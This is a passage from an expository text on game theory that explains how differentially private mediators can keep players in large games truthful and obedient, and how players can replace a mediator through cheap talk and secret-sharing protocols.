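Both outcomes are Nash equilibria whatever the types are, because a player who switches alone matches nobody and loses 1. The game is also large, in the sense that one player's switch changes any other player's payoff by at most 1.2/(*n* − 1), which is 0.0012 with 1,001 players.

Now suppose the mediator counts the players who report that they are A-fans, and recommends that everyone play A if the number is even and B if it is odd. Its recommendation is always an exact equilibrium. But if 501 of the 1,001 players are A-fans and everyone reports honestly, everyone plays B and each A-fan gets 1. If one A-fan claims to be a B-fan, the count falls to 500, everyone else plays A, and she gets 1.2 by playing A too. She gains 0.2 by lying, and she would gain just as much in a game with a million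 players.

A strong mediator has the same problem, because the A-fan can opt out instead of lying. Opting out also reduces the count to 500, and she can then play A without being told to.

The Nash condition doesn't prevent this because it covers only the case where a player changes her own action and everyone else's stays the same. As Rogers and Roth explain, a player's report can change the actions the mediator suggests to everybody. The size of the game limits each player's effect on the others' payoffs, but not her effect on the mediator's calculation.

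A designer who relied on a prior might miss the problem. If each player is independently as likely to be an A-fan as a B-fan, an A-fan considers odd and even totals equally likely. A lie is then as likely to lower her payoff by 0.2 as to raise it by 0.2, so honesty is optimal and the rule is a communication equilibrium. But an A-fan who thought that the total was odd with probability 60% would expect to gain 0.04 by lying, and one who knew that it was odd would gain 0.2. The ex-post condition rules out such gains from lying.

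Counting odd and even numbers is an artificial way to choose an equilibrium, but more natural rules can be unstable too. Kearns and colleagues describe a large group of people who will all go to either the beach or the mountains, with a mediator that sends everyone to the place the minority prefers. If mountain lovers are only just in the majority, any one of them can end that majority by opting out, which raises her payoff from 5 to 10. They add that this kind of instability is common. The linear program that finds the best correlated equilibrium can have a completely different solution after a small change in the data.

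### Joint differential privacy

The mediator therefore needs a way to compute equilibria that doesn't depend much on any one report. Kearns and colleagues used differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced in 2006 to limit the harm that people might suffer by letting others use their data. It requires that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar noticed a year later that this also gives people little reason to lie, since a lie hardly affects what happens.

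Ordinary differential privacy is too strict for a mediator because it also limits how much a player's report can affect her own advice. A navigation app would have to give nearly the same directions to a driver going to the airport as to one going into town. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (2025), which applies the same ideas to networks of agents that solve a problem together, also notes that a person has no reason to report honestly if her report has almost no effect on any of the results, including her own.

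Joint differential privacy covers only the advice to the other players. Write *μ*(*C* | *t*, *s*) for the probability that the recommendations to everyone except one player fall in the set *C*, when she reports *t* and the others report *s*. A mediator satisfies (*ε*, *δ*)-joint differential privacy if

*μ*(*C* | *t*, *s*) ≤ exp(*ε*) *μ*(*C* | *t′*, *s*) + *δ*

for every player, every pair of reports *t* and *t′* (including ⊥), every *s* and every set *C*. If *ε* is 0.01 and *δ* is 0, for example, an event that has a probability of 50% after one report has a probability of at most 50.5% after any other. The number *δ* allows for a small additional change. Smaller values of both mean more privacy.

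The definition covers all the other players' recommendations together, so even if those players pooled their advice, they would learn very little about a player's type as long as she kept her own advice private.

The odd-or-even rule fails this test. One report can change the probability that the others hear "A" from 0 to 1, so the inequality holds only if *δ* is 1, which means no privacy at all. A smoother rule passes. If *k* of the *n* players report that they are A-fans, the mediator recommends A to everyone with probability *k*/*n* and B to everyone otherwise. One report changes the probability by only 1/*n*, so the inequality holds with *ε* equal to 0 and *δ* equal to 1/*n*. The mediator still always recommends an exact equilibrium, and an A-fan who lied would only make A less likely.

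Privacy alone doesn't make people honest or obedient. An app that picked a random route to each driver's stated destination would be perfectly private, but drivers would ignore it. The advice also has to be an equilibrium, and the type of equilibrium determines whether the mediator can be weak or has to be strong.

### Private Nash equilibria give a weak mediator

A list of actions is an *η*-approximate pure Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than *η* by changing her own action. Suppose all payoffs are between 0 and *U*, and a mediator has two properties:

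- It satisfies (*ε*, *δ*)-joint differential privacy.
- For any list of reported types, with probability at least 1 − *β*, it recommends an *η*-approximate pure Nash equilibrium of the complete-information game with those types.

By the first theorem of Kearns and colleagues, being truthful and obedient is then an approximate ex-post Nash equilibrium of the weakly mediated game, and no player can gain more than

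*η* + *U*(*ε* + *δ* + *β*)

by deviating. Here is the proof. Take a player of type *t*, and suppose the others have types *s* and are truthful and obedient. She considers reporting *t′* (or opting out) and using the plan *f*. Let *V*(*c*) be the most that a player of type *t* could get if she knew that the others would play *c*.

1. If she is truthful and obedient, she gets E[*u*(*a*, *c*; *t*) | *t*, *s*].
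2. This is at least E[*V*(*c*) | *t*, *s*] − *η* − *Uβ*. When the mediator succeeds in recommending an approximate Nash equilibrium, her action is within *η* of her best response to *c*. It fails with probability at most *β*, and a failure costs her at most *U*.
3. E[*V*(*c*) | *t*, *s*] is at least E[*V*(*c*) | *t′*, *s*] − *U*(*ε* + *δ*). This step uses privacy. *V*(*c*) depends only on what the mediator recommends to the others, and every event involving those recommendations is at least exp(−*ε*) times as likely after *t* as after *t′*, minus *δ*. Since exp(−*ε*) is at least 1 − *ε*, and *V*(*c*) is between 0 and *U*, the two averages differ by at most *U*(*ε* + *δ*) in this direction.
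4. E[*V*(*c*) | *t′*, *s*] is at least E[*u*(*f*(*a*), *c*; *t*) | *t′*, *s*], which is what she gets by deviating. No plan can do better against *c* than the best response to *c*.
5. Putting the steps together, her payoff from deviating is at most her payoff from honesty and obedience plus *η* + *U*(*ε* + *δ* + *β*).

The proof covers double deviations without treating them separately. Even if a player lied to get more informative advice and learned exactly what everyone else was about to do, she could get at most *V*(*c*), and an honest player already gets nearly that much in a Nash equilibrium. A lie could therefore help her much only by changing what the others do, and privacy limits how much a lie can change that.

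### Private correlated equilibria give a strong mediator

Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, and for many large games nobody knows how to compute them privately. Correlated equilibria are easier, so Kearns and colleagues prove a second theorem for a mediator that satisfies the same privacy condition but computes an *η*-approximate correlated equilibrium, again with probability at least 1 − *β*. In such an equilibrium, no plan for using the advice raises a player's expected payoff by more than *η*. The strongly mediated game has the same bound, *η* + *U*(*ε* + *δ* + *β*).

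Since a strong mediator checks types, a player can deviate in only two ways. If she opts in and then disobeys, she gains at most *η* + *Uβ* by the definition of an approximate correlated equilibrium. If she opts out and plays some action *b*, the proof takes three steps:

1. Her payoff from opting in and obeying is at least E[*u*(*b*, *c*; *t*) | *t*, *s*] − *η* − *Uβ*, because she could have opted in and played *b* whatever the mediator recommended.
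2. E[*u*(*b*, *c*; *t*) | *t*, *s*] is at least E[*u*(*b*, *c*; *t*) | ⊥, *s*] − *U*(*ε* + *δ*), by joint privacy. With *b* fixed, her payoff depends only on what the others do.
3. E[*u*(*b*, *c*; *t*) | ⊥, *s*] is exactly what she gets by opting out.

The second step would not work for a player who could lie. She would play *f*(*a*) instead of a fixed action, and joint privacy doesn't limit how much her own advice *a* can reveal about *c*.

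### The bound in minutes

Suppose no trip in a city takes more than an hour, and let a driver's payoff be 60 minus the length of her trip in minutes, so that *U* is 60. An app recommends routes that are within half a minute of each driver's best response, with *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = *β* = 0.001. The bound is then

0.5 + 60 × (0.01 + 0.001 + 0.001) = 1.22 minutes.

If the app recommends Nash equilibria, no driver can save more than 1.22 minutes on average by lying, opting out, disobeying or any combination of these, even if she knows every other driver's destination. If it recommends correlated equilibria, the same is true as long as it can check destinations. With *ε* = 0.1, the bound would be 6.62 minutes, which might well tempt people. A designer can usually reduce *ε* by adding noise to the calculation, but this makes the recommended routes less accurate and increases *η*.

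The bound is only an upper limit. It is 1.2/*n* for the smoother A-or-B rule, even though nobody has any reason to lie under that rule. The constants depend on how payoffs are scaled. Cummings and colleagues let payoffs range from −1 to 1 and get *η* + 2(2*ε* + *β* + *δ*) for the first theorem.

### Why correlated advice needs verification

Unlike a strong mediator, a weak mediator needs more than a private correlated equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues show this with a game in which two players each go to the beach or the mountains. Player 1 has no private information and doesn't care what happens. Player 2 gets 1/2 for going to the beach. She also gets 1 for going to the same place as player 1 if she is social, or to a different place if she is antisocial.

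The mediator tosses a fair coin to decide where to send player 1. If player 2 reports that she is social, it sends her to the beach. If she reports that she is antisocial, it sends her wherever player 1 isn't going.

Both types are willing to obey. A social player expects 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 at the beach and only 1/2 in the mountains. An antisocial player who obeys always avoids player 1. She gets 3/2 when sent to the beach and 1 when sent to the mountains, while disobeying would give her 0 and 1/2 respectively. The mediator therefore recommends an exact correlated equilibrium for each type. The mediator is also perfectly private, with *ε* and *δ* both 0, because player 2's report has no effect on what player 1 hears.

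But a social player can do better by lying:

| Social player's report | Obeys | Does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| "Social" | 1 | 1/2 |
| "Antisocial" | 1/4 | 5/4 |

If she claims to be antisocial, the advice she gets reveals where player 1 is going. She then does the opposite of what the mediator recommends and always meets player 1, half the time at the beach for 3/2 and half the time in the mountains for 1, for an average of 5/4. This is a double deviation, like Dana's false report about the parade. If the mediator could check her type, she could only opt out, and going to the beach without advice would give her 1, the same as she gets by being honest.

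The example also works in a large game. Suppose a thousand people who don't care where they go replace player 1, and the mediator tosses one coin to decide where to send them all. Player 2's payoff of 1 is replaced by the share of them who go where she does, or the share who don't. No single person's choice changes her payoff by more than 0.001, but she still gets 5/4 by lying and 1 by being honest.

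The first theorem doesn't apply because step 2 of its proof fails. A social player 2 who knew where player 1 was going would get 5/4 on average, but the advice she gets after reporting honestly gives her only 1. The mediator can fix this by recommending Nash equilibria instead. It still tosses a coin to decide where to send player 1, but it now sends a social player 2 to the same place. She gets 5/4 by reporting honestly, and she can't learn anything more by lying.

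This solution tells each player everything that would help her choose, so the mediator loses one of its main tools, which is keeping players unsure of what others will do. In Chicken, a mediator that keeps each driver unsure of the other's move can give both an average payoff of 5.25. If it could recommend only pure Nash equilibria, one driver would always dare while the other swerved, and tossing a coin to choose between the two equilibria would give each driver an average payoff of 4.5.

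## In which large games do such mediators exist, and how exact are they?

Under the two incentive theorems, a strong mediator needs an algorithm that finds approximate correlated equilibria with joint differential privacy, and a weak mediator needs one that does the same for Nash equilibria. Kearns and colleagues give an algorithm for correlated equilibria that works in every large game where payoffs depend on the other players' actions but not on their types. Algorithms for Nash equilibria exist only for games with more structure.

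All of these algorithms protect privacy in the same way. The mediator simulates how people might play, keeps a record of the simulation, such as the number of cars on each road, and adds random noise to the record. It then works out each player's action from the noisy record and her own report. Even if the mediator posted the noisy record publicly, the other players' recommendations would reveal no more about a player than the record does. The designer therefore only has to make the record differentially private in the ordinary sense to get joint differential privacy.

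The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which makes large values exponentially less likely than small ones. If one report can change a number by at most *λ*, adding Laplace noise of typical size *b* makes that number differentially private with *ε* = *λ*/*b* and *δ* = 0. In a large game *λ* is small, so a little noise is enough.

### A strong mediator that simulates learning

Suppose that payoffs are between 0 and 1, that each of *n* players has *k* actions, and that one player's action changes another's payoff by at most *λ*. The strong mediator of Kearns and colleagues works as follows:

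1. It gives every simulated player a probability for each of her actions. At the start, all actions are equally likely.
2. For each player and each action, it computes a loss, which is 1 minus the expected payoff from that action against the others' current probabilities.
3. It adds Laplace noise of size *b* to every loss.
4. Each simulated player moves probability towards actions with low noisy losses, using a learning rule with low swap regret.
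5. After *T* rounds, the mediator picks one round at random, draws an action for each player from her probabilities in that round, and recommends it.

A player's swap regret is the most she could have gained per round by applying a fixed plan to her choices, such as "play right whenever I played left". Some learning rules make swap regret shrink in proportion to 1/√*T*, whatever losses the player faces. A player who disobeys the mediator also applies a fixed plan, to the actions recommended to her. Because each recommendation comes from a random round, her expected gain from the plan equals her average gain over all the rounds. If everyone's swap regret is low, the recommendations therefore form an approximate correlated equilibrium.

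The record consists of *nkT* noisy losses, which seems a lot of places for one person's type to leak out. But a player's report affects the others' losses only through her own simulated probabilities. However much those change, each expected loss changes by at most *λ*. The others will react to these changes in later rounds, but they react to the noisy losses, which already protect her. The total privacy cost of many noisy numbers grows roughly with the square root of how many there are, so the mediator needs noise of size

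*b* = (*λ*/*ε*) √(8*nkT* ln(1/*δ*)).

If *λ* is 1/*n*, this is proportional to √(*kT*/*n*)/*ε*, so the noise shrinks as the game grows, even though there are more losses to protect.

Running the simulation for longer requires more noise in each round, but the noise also averages out over more rounds. These effects cancel, so the noise adds an error of order *λk*√*n*/*ε*, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of rounds *T*. The number of rounds is still limited because the proof requires the noisy losses to stay between 0 and 1. With *λ* = 1/*n*, this gives an equilibrium with an error *η* of order *k*/(*ε*√*n*).

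A player's possible gain from opting out or disobeying is at most *η* + *ε* plus two small terms. The best compromise between *η* and *ε* sets *ε* to about √*k*/*n*^(1/4). The total is then of order

√*k* · *n*^(−1/4).

For other values of *λ* it is of order *n*^(1/4) √(*kλ*), so it goes to zero as long as each player's influence shrinks somewhat faster than 1/√*n*.

The factor √*k* is a problem when players have many actions. A driver crossing a city could have a million possible routes, which would make √*k* 1,000. Kearns and colleagues also describe a mediator whose error depends only on the logarithms of the number of actions and the number of types, but its running time is exponential in the number of players.

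### A weak mediator that counts cars

Simulated learning is not enough for a weak mediator, because the players' probabilities in any single round may be far from a Nash equilibrium. The players have little regret only when all the rounds are taken together. In congestion games, the mediator can use a simpler process that leads to a Nash equilibrium. Rogers and Roth built the first weak mediator for large congestion games, and Kearns and colleagues give the version described here.

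A congestion game has *m* facilities, such as roads. Each player chooses a set of facilities to use, and her type determines which sets she can choose, as a driver's destination determines her possible routes. Each facility has a cost between 0 and 1 that depends only on how many players use it, and a player's total cost is the sum of the costs of the facilities she uses.

Suppose drivers take turns switching to the route with the lowest cost to them. This process stops because each switch lowers a quantity called the potential. Each road contributes to the potential the sum of its costs with one user, with two users, and so on up to its current number of users. If a sixth driver joins a road, the potential rises by the cost of that road with six users, which is exactly her cost there. When a driver switches routes, the potential therefore changes by the same amount as her own cost. The potential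 always lies between 0 and *mn*, so if every switch saves the driver at least *α*/2, there can be at most 2*mn*/*α* switches.

The mediator simulates this process, but its simulated drivers see only noisy counts of the cars on each road. A driver switches only if another route looks at least *α* faster. The designer sets *α* to more than four times the largest likely error in a route's estimated travel time, so every switch actually saves at least *α*/2.

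Keeping a running count private is hard because the count changes many times. The mediator uses a method by Chan, Shi and Song that records the net change over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, and adds separate noise to each block. For a million steps, any count is then the sum of about 20 blocks, and one driver's switch affects only about 20 of them.

The amount of noise also depends on how often one driver can switch, since each switch reveals a little more about her. This is where the size of the game helps:

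1. Just after a driver has switched, she can save almost nothing by switching again.
2. Each switch by somebody else increases what she could save by at most *λ*.
3. She waits until she can save about *α*, so the others must make at least *α*/(2*λ*) switches before she moves again.
4. Since there are at most 2*mn*/*α* switches in total, she makes at most 4*mnλ*/*α*² of them.

With *λ* = 1/*n*, each driver switches at most 4*m*/*α*² times, regardless of the number of drivers. For two roads and *α* = 0.1, the limit is 800 switches, whether the city has ten thousand drivers or a hundred million. The mediator can therefore use the same amount of noise in both cities, and an error of fifty cars matters much less in the larger one.

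The resulting Nash equilibrium has an error of order (*m*²/(*nε*))^(1/3). A driver's total cost can be as high as *m*, so imperfect privacy adds up to *mε* to what she can gain by lying. The best choice of *ε* makes the total

*m*^(3/4) · *n*^(−1/4),

again leaving out logarithms.

Monderer and Shapley showed that every game with a potential is equivalent to a congestion game. But the equivalent congestion game can require exponentially many facilities in the number of players, which makes the bound useless. The mediator therefore helps only in games that have a short description in terms of facilities.

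### A weak mediator that can choose the equilibrium

Cummings and colleagues extend weak mediators to aggregative games, in which a player's payoff depends on her own action and on *d* totals to which everyone's actions contribute. In a congestion game, each total is the number of players using a particular facility. Aggregative games also include anonymous games, where payoffs depend on how many players choose each action.

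Here is an invented example with one total, the share *s* of people who use a new payment app. One fifth of them like it enough to use it whatever the others do, and 30% would never use it. The remaining half get *s* − 0.4 from using it and 0 from not using it. The mediator tries different guesses for *s* and works out who would want to use the app if each guess were right:

| Guess for *s* | Share who would use the app | Can the guess be right? |
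|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Yes |
| 40% | Anything from 20% to 70% | Yes |
| 50% | 70% | No |
| 70% | 70% | Yes |

At a guess of 40%, the middle group is indifferent, so two-fifths of its members can use the app, which makes the total match the guess. In general, the mediator solves a linear program for each guess to check whether players can split among their nearly best actions so as to produce the guessed totals.

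The game has three equilibria, and the mediator can choose among them. If the designer wants as many users as possible, the mediator recommends the equilibrium with 70% users. The mediators of Kearns and colleagues guarantee some approximate equilibrium but don't let the designer choose which. Cummings and colleagues let the designer set any linear objective, meaning one that adds up a separate score for each player's action. Their mediator gets close to the best value that any approximate equilibrium of a given accuracy achieves.

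The linear program may assign a player a probability distribution over actions. The mediator then draws an action from it for her in advance, and because each player has little influence, these draws hardly change the totals.

The mediator must protect the players' reports both when it selects a guess and when it divides the players. The number of possible guesses is exponential in *d*, but the mediator has to reveal only the one it selects, and it can do so with error that grows only in proportion to *d*. To divide the players, it starts with rough probabilities and repeatedly announces, with some noise, which total is furthest from its target. Each simulated player adjusts her own probabilities in response.

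When *d* is small, this gives a Nash equilibrium with an error of order 1/√(*nε*), which grows more slowly than the strong mediator's *k*/(*ε*√*n*) as *ε* gets smaller. The designer can therefore afford more privacy, and the total error falls faster as the game grows:

√*d* · *n*^(−1/3).

The number of actions appears only inside logarithms, and there can be infinitely many types. But the running time is exponential in *d*, so the method is practical only when a few totals describe the game.

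With a single total, the error falls to order *n*^(−1/2), even if the total isn't a sum. When no guess works, the mediator combines best responses to two nearby guesses. Suppose that a guess of 40% would lead to more than 40% and a guess of 41% to less than 41%. The mediator starts with everyone's best response to one guess and switches players one at a time to their best response to the other. Each switch moves the total only slightly, so at some point the total is very close to the target, and everyone is playing a nearly best response to it.

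Cummings and colleagues apply their main result to a market in which each trader can buy one unit of a security, sell one or do neither. A market maker sets a price between 0 and 1. The price is ½ when there are as many buyers as sellers, and rises by 1/*w* for each extra buyer until it reaches 1. A larger *w* gives each trader less influence on the price and so less reason to mislead the mediator, but the market maker then reacts more slowly to excess demand and can lose up to *w*/16 per security.

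With 100 million traders and *w* = 1 million, the error per security is of order 0.05 and the market maker can lose up to 62,500. Raising *w* to 10 million reduces the error to about 0.01 but increases the possible loss to 625,000. In a large market, the market maker can keep both the error and its loss per trader small by choosing *w* well above √*n* and well below *n*.

### What the rates mean in numbers

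The table applies the three main rates to small examples in which each player's influence is of order 1/*n*. It gives the error as a share of the range of possible payoffs, and leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Mediator | Example | 10,000 players | 100 million players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, any large game | 4 actions | 20% | 2% |
| Weak, congestion game | 16 roads | 5% | 0.5% |
| Weak, aggregative game | 4 totals | 5% | 0.2% |

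Multiplying the number of players by 10,000 reduces the error by a factor of 10 for the first two mediators and about 22 for the third. These rates are the reliable part of the table, because the factors it omits can be very large. Kearns and colleagues give enough of the constants to check this for the strong mediator. With two actions, *λ* = 1/*n*, and both *β* and *δ* set to 0.001, their formulas give a bound above 1 even for 100 million players, which guarantees nothing because payoffs are between 0 and 1. The bound drops below 1 at between half a billion and several billion players, depending on how one fills in the details of the proof.

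These bounds cover the worst possible game and combination of types, so a real mediator might do much better. But the theorems alone don't show that such a mediator would work in a city of a million drivers.

### Why the equilibrium cannot be exact

A mediator without a prior cannot always both recommend an exact equilibrium and make honesty exactly optimal. Kearns and colleagues show this with another game about the beach and the mountains. Player 1 gets 1 for going to her favourite place and 0 for going to the other one, but loses a small amount, say 0.01, if player 2 goes to the same place. Player 2 has no private information and gets 0.01 for being where player 1 is.

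Whatever player 1's type, the complete-information game has only one equilibrium, in which she goes to her favourite place and player 2 follows. Suppose a weak mediator always recommends the equilibrium for the type she reports. If she prefers the mountains, she gets 0.99 by saying so, but she can get 1 by claiming to prefer the beach, because the mediator then sends player 2 there and she can go to the mountains alone.

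A strong mediator has the same difficulty when there are many players like player 1. Suppose 500 prefer the mountains, 500 prefer the beach, and player 2 wants to join the larger group. The groups are equal, so the mediator can send her to either place. If there is any chance that it will choose the mountains, a mountain lover can gain by opting out, because the mediator then counts 500 beach lovers and 499 mountain lovers and sends player 2 to the beach.

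The gain in these examples is only 0.01, which is the most that player 2 can change anyone else's payoff. The examples therefore rule out exact equilibria but leave close approximations possible.

### How exact a private equilibrium can be

Kearns and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any algorithm that computes equilibria with joint differential privacy. For a fixed level of privacy, in some games with *n* players, two actions each and influence of order 1/*n*, the error must be at least of order 1/√(*n* log *n*). Ignoring constants, this bound is about 0.003 for 10,000 players and 0.00002 for 100 million.

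The proof uses a game to extract secrets. Some players each hold a secret bit, 0 or 1, and get a payoff of 1 for playing it. The other players form small teams, and each team does best when its actions spell out, in binary, the share of players in a certain group who hold a 1. Anyone who sees the teams' recommendations can then work out these shares to within 36 times the error of the equilibrium. Earlier work on privacy had shown that no private algorithm can answer many questions of this kind very accurately, so the equilibrium cannot be very accurate.

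At a fixed level of privacy, the strong mediator's equilibrium has an error of order *k*/√*n*, which is close to this limit when there are two actions. Its overall error is larger, of order *n*^(−1/4), because the designer also has to make *ε* small to keep players from opting out. The limit applies to private algorithms for large games in general. It does not rule out a more exact mediator that keeps players honest in some other way, and private algorithms can have smaller errors in games with more structure. In a game with a single total, for example, the algorithm of Cummings and colleagues has an error of order 1/*n* at a fixed level of privacy, up to logarithms.

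### Good equilibria and bad ones

An approximate equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for everyone. Barman and Ligett proved in 2015 that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find an approximate correlated equilibrium of a general game with any meaningful guarantee about total welfare. The obstacle is computing time, so a mediator would face it even if it knew everyone's type.

Kearns and colleagues point to one class of games that avoids the problem, the smooth games that Tim Roughgarden studied. Every approximate correlated equilibrium of a smooth game achieves a substantial share of the best possible welfare, so any equilibrium the mediator finds will be reasonably good. In aggregative games with few totals, the designer can choose the equilibrium by a linear objective, but total welfare is often not linear.

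When even the best equilibrium is poor, advice alone can't help much, and the designer has to change the game. *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2015) does this for traffic by letting a weak mediator set tolls as well as suggest routes. Drivers can still lie, disobey or opt out, but they must pay the toll on any road they take.

Suppose 100 drivers can choose between a highway, which takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and a back road that always takes 100 minutes. In equilibrium at least 99 of them take the highway, and the average trip takes 99 minutes or more. If they split evenly, the average falls to 75 minutes. But a driver on the back road could then save 49 minutes by switching to the highway.

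The right toll charges each driver for the delay she causes to others. When 50 drivers use the highway, each of them makes the other 49 a minute slower, so the toll should be worth 49 minutes. A highway driver's time and toll then total 50 + 49 = 99 minutes. A back-road driver who switched would have a total of 51 + 49 = 100, the same as she has now, so nobody gains by switching. Counting the toll, however, drivers are no better off unless the money is returned to them in some form. The paper counts only time on the road.

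In a real network, the right tolls depend on where everyone is going, and drivers might lie to make their own roads cheaper. The mediator of Rogers and colleagues therefore takes these steps:

1. It computes a nearly optimal set of routes with joint differential privacy.
2. It adds noise to the number of cars on each road and sets the tolls from these noisy counts. Everyone sees the tolls, so they need ordinary differential privacy.
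3. Because of the noise, a few drivers may still want a different route. It gives them their best one, and there are too few of them to disturb the rest.

Honesty and obedience are then an approximate ex-post Nash equilibrium, in which a driver could gain an amount of order *m*^(3/2) *n*^(4/5) by deviating, where *m* is the number of roads. The average delay is within order *mn*^(4/5) of the optimum. These numbers look large because the delay on a road in the model can grow in proportion to the number of drivers, up to *n*. Relative to *n*, the error falls as *n*^(−1/5), which is slower than for the other mediators. Going from 10,000 drivers to 100 million reduces this relative error by a factor of only about six.

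### Do all large games have a weak mediator?

Kearns and colleagues left open whether every large game has a weak mediator. Cummings and colleagues called this the most interesting open question in the area, and nobody seems to have answered it as of late 2026.

Such a mediator would always have something suitable to recommend, because a game with many players has an approximate Nash equilibrium without randomization if each player's influence is small enough. Yaron Azrieli and Eran Shmaya proved this in *Lipschitz Games* (2011). With a fixed number of actions, it is enough for the influence to shrink faster than 1/√(*n* log *n*), so games with influence of order 1/*n* qualify. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in which players may randomize. If all the players in such a large game draw their actions from it, the randomness mostly averages out, and the actions they draw are likely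 to be close to an equilibrium themselves.

The difficulty is choosing an equilibrium in a way that hardly depends on any one report. In the game where A-fans and B-fans all want to match each other, a smoother rule met this requirement after the odd-or-even rule failed to. Nobody has shown that every large game has such a rule, or found a large game without one.

Finding these equilibria is also hard. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) notes that letting players switch to better actions often works in games with a potential but has no obvious counterpart in large games generally. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2022) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it about as hard as finding Nash equilibria in games of any kind. A weak mediator for all large games would therefore probably be too slow to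 use. Cummings and colleagues expected this, but whether such a mediator exists is an open question even if computing time doesn't matter.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games*, study how players in a network can find an equilibrium privately without a central mediator. Each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and earns the average payoff, and the players find the equilibrium by exchanging noisy messages. If an eavesdropper can see all the messages, the error and the loss of privacy cannot both become small, however many players there are. For instance, an average error below 1/112 requires a privacy loss of at least 0.55, on a scale similar to *ε*. This doesn't contradict the results for large games, because a player with only one or two neighbours is strongly affected by what each one does.

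When the eavesdropper sees only one player's messages, both the error and the average loss of privacy in Liu and colleagues' algorithm shrink as the network grows. But the algorithm finds coarse correlated equilibria, in which players have no reason to reject the advice before they hear it but may want to disobey it afterwards. A weak mediator needs a stronger guarantee, and it must also limit what all the other players' recommendations reveal together. Liu and colleagues leave other kinds of games to future work.

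Differential privacy may not be the only way to build a weak mediator. Cummings and colleagues point out that a mediator could even be deterministic, as long as no player gains much by misleading it. But they knew of no other method as general as differential privacy.

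## Can the players get the same results by talking to one another?

The players must trust every mediator described so far. Gerardi (2000) points out in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* that using a machine does not remove this need, because somebody impartial has to program it. The players would not need a mediator if they could get the same results by talking directly. Economists call this cheap talk when the messages do not directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them. What it can achieve depends mostly on the number of players.

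### One sender and one receiver

In the sender-receiver game, the receiver gets 2 without any information and up to 2.5 with a weak mediator. Suppose that the sender sends him a message herself. Type a gets 2, 0 and −1 from actions x, y and z, and type b gets 1, 2 and 0. The receiver plays x only if type b's probability is at most 1/3, and z only if it is at least 2/3. No message can then lead to x:

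1. If some message led to x, type a would always send a message of that kind, because 2 is the most she can get.
2. Any other message would reveal type b. The receiver would respond with z, and she would get 0.
3. Type b would therefore also send only messages that lead to x, which give her 1.
4. Both types are equally likely, so after at least one of these messages the receiver would think type b at least as likely as type a. He would not play x.

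The receiver may also randomize, either between x and y or between y and z. Type a sends only the messages whose response is closest to x, and type b must send the same messages or reveal her type. Every message sent therefore leads to the same response. When the types are equally likely, that response must be y, and the receiver gets 2.

Longer conversations don't help in this game, even if the receiver can answer. By the same argument, any response the receiver chooses after the last round was already best for him before it. So the players could drop that round, then the one before it, and so on until none were left.

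*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that a mediator between one informed player and one decision maker adds nothing if it only passes on or holds back what it hears, because the informed player could do the same herself. To help, the mediator has to add noise, which she cannot credibly do. When both players have secrets, a mediator can also use one player's report without showing it to the other. The car park app relies on this, and Dai and Merotto showed that public announcements therefore cannot replace the app.

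### How a group can replace the mediator

In a larger group, several players can share the mediator's work so that none of them knows enough to misuse it. Suppose two onlookers, Hana and Hugo, want to advise the drivers in Chicken. They want to choose with equal probability between three pairs of actions: both drivers swerve, only the row driver dares, or only the column driver dares. A simplified version of one of Gerardi's examples works like this:

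1. Hana secretly assigns the colours red, blue and green to the three pairs at random.
2. Hugo secretly picks a colour at random and tells it to the drivers, but not to Hana.
3. Hana privately gives each driver a key that shows the driver's own action for each colour.

The row driver's key might be "red: swerve, blue: dare, green: swerve". If Hugo tells her "red", she swerves, but she can't tell whether red means that both drivers swerve or that the column driver dares. She learns exactly what she would have learned from a mediator's advice to swerve. Hugo doesn't know what the colours mean, and Hana doesn't know which colour he picked.

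This is also a jointly controlled lottery, which means no single person can bias the result. Even if Hugo always picks red, Hana's random colours make all three pairs equally likely.

However, Hugo can still cheat when he passes on the result. If he owns a repair shop, he might tell the drivers different colours. Both would then dare one time in six, which never happens when he is honest.

Imre Bárány's 1992 protocol guards against this by having two players send every message to a third. If the two versions differ, the receiver stops the conversation, and the players check the record to find out who cheated. They then punish her by playing whatever hurts her most. With four or more players and no private types, the protocol can reproduce any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. It is limited to these because the players draw lots from a finite set. Eight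 equally likely lots can produce a probability of 3/8, but no finite number can produce exactly 1/√2.

*Universal Mechanisms* (Forges 1990) extended the approach to games with private information. Forges constructed a single scheme of plain conversation that can replace any communication system in any game with at least four players. In her scheme, the players also talk before they learn their types, but Gerardi later showed that talking afterwards is enough.

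Elchanan Ben-Porath noticed that the punishment in these protocols may hurt the players who carry it out, and that a player who notices cheating may prefer not to report it. He therefore required the punishment to be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the original game that every type of every player likes less than the mediated outcome. Some outcomes have no such punishment. In the sender-receiver game, for example, type b gets 4/3 under the receiver's best rule but 2 in the only equilibrium without communication. That equilibrium would not punish her even if onlookers with nothing at stake were added to the game.

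Gerardi's protocol needs no punishments. Three players send each message to a fourth, who believes the majority, so a single liar has no effect. This takes at least five players, because with four, everyone except the receiver would send each message, and they would all know her recommendation.

Gerardi proves that five or more players can achieve every communication equilibrium by talking to one another if payoffs and prior probabilities are rational numbers and every type profile is possible. His result uses sequential equilibrium, which requires players to act optimally even after messages that nobody was supposed to send.

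### Splitting secrets

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) reduces the number of players needed from five to four by using a method from cryptography. Each player splits her type into shares, none of which reveals anything on its own. A standard way to do this uses a straight line. Suppose Ann's type is 3. She picks a random slope, say 2, and gives player *i* the remainder when 3 + 2*i* is divided by 7. The four players, including Ann, get 5, 0, 2 and 4.

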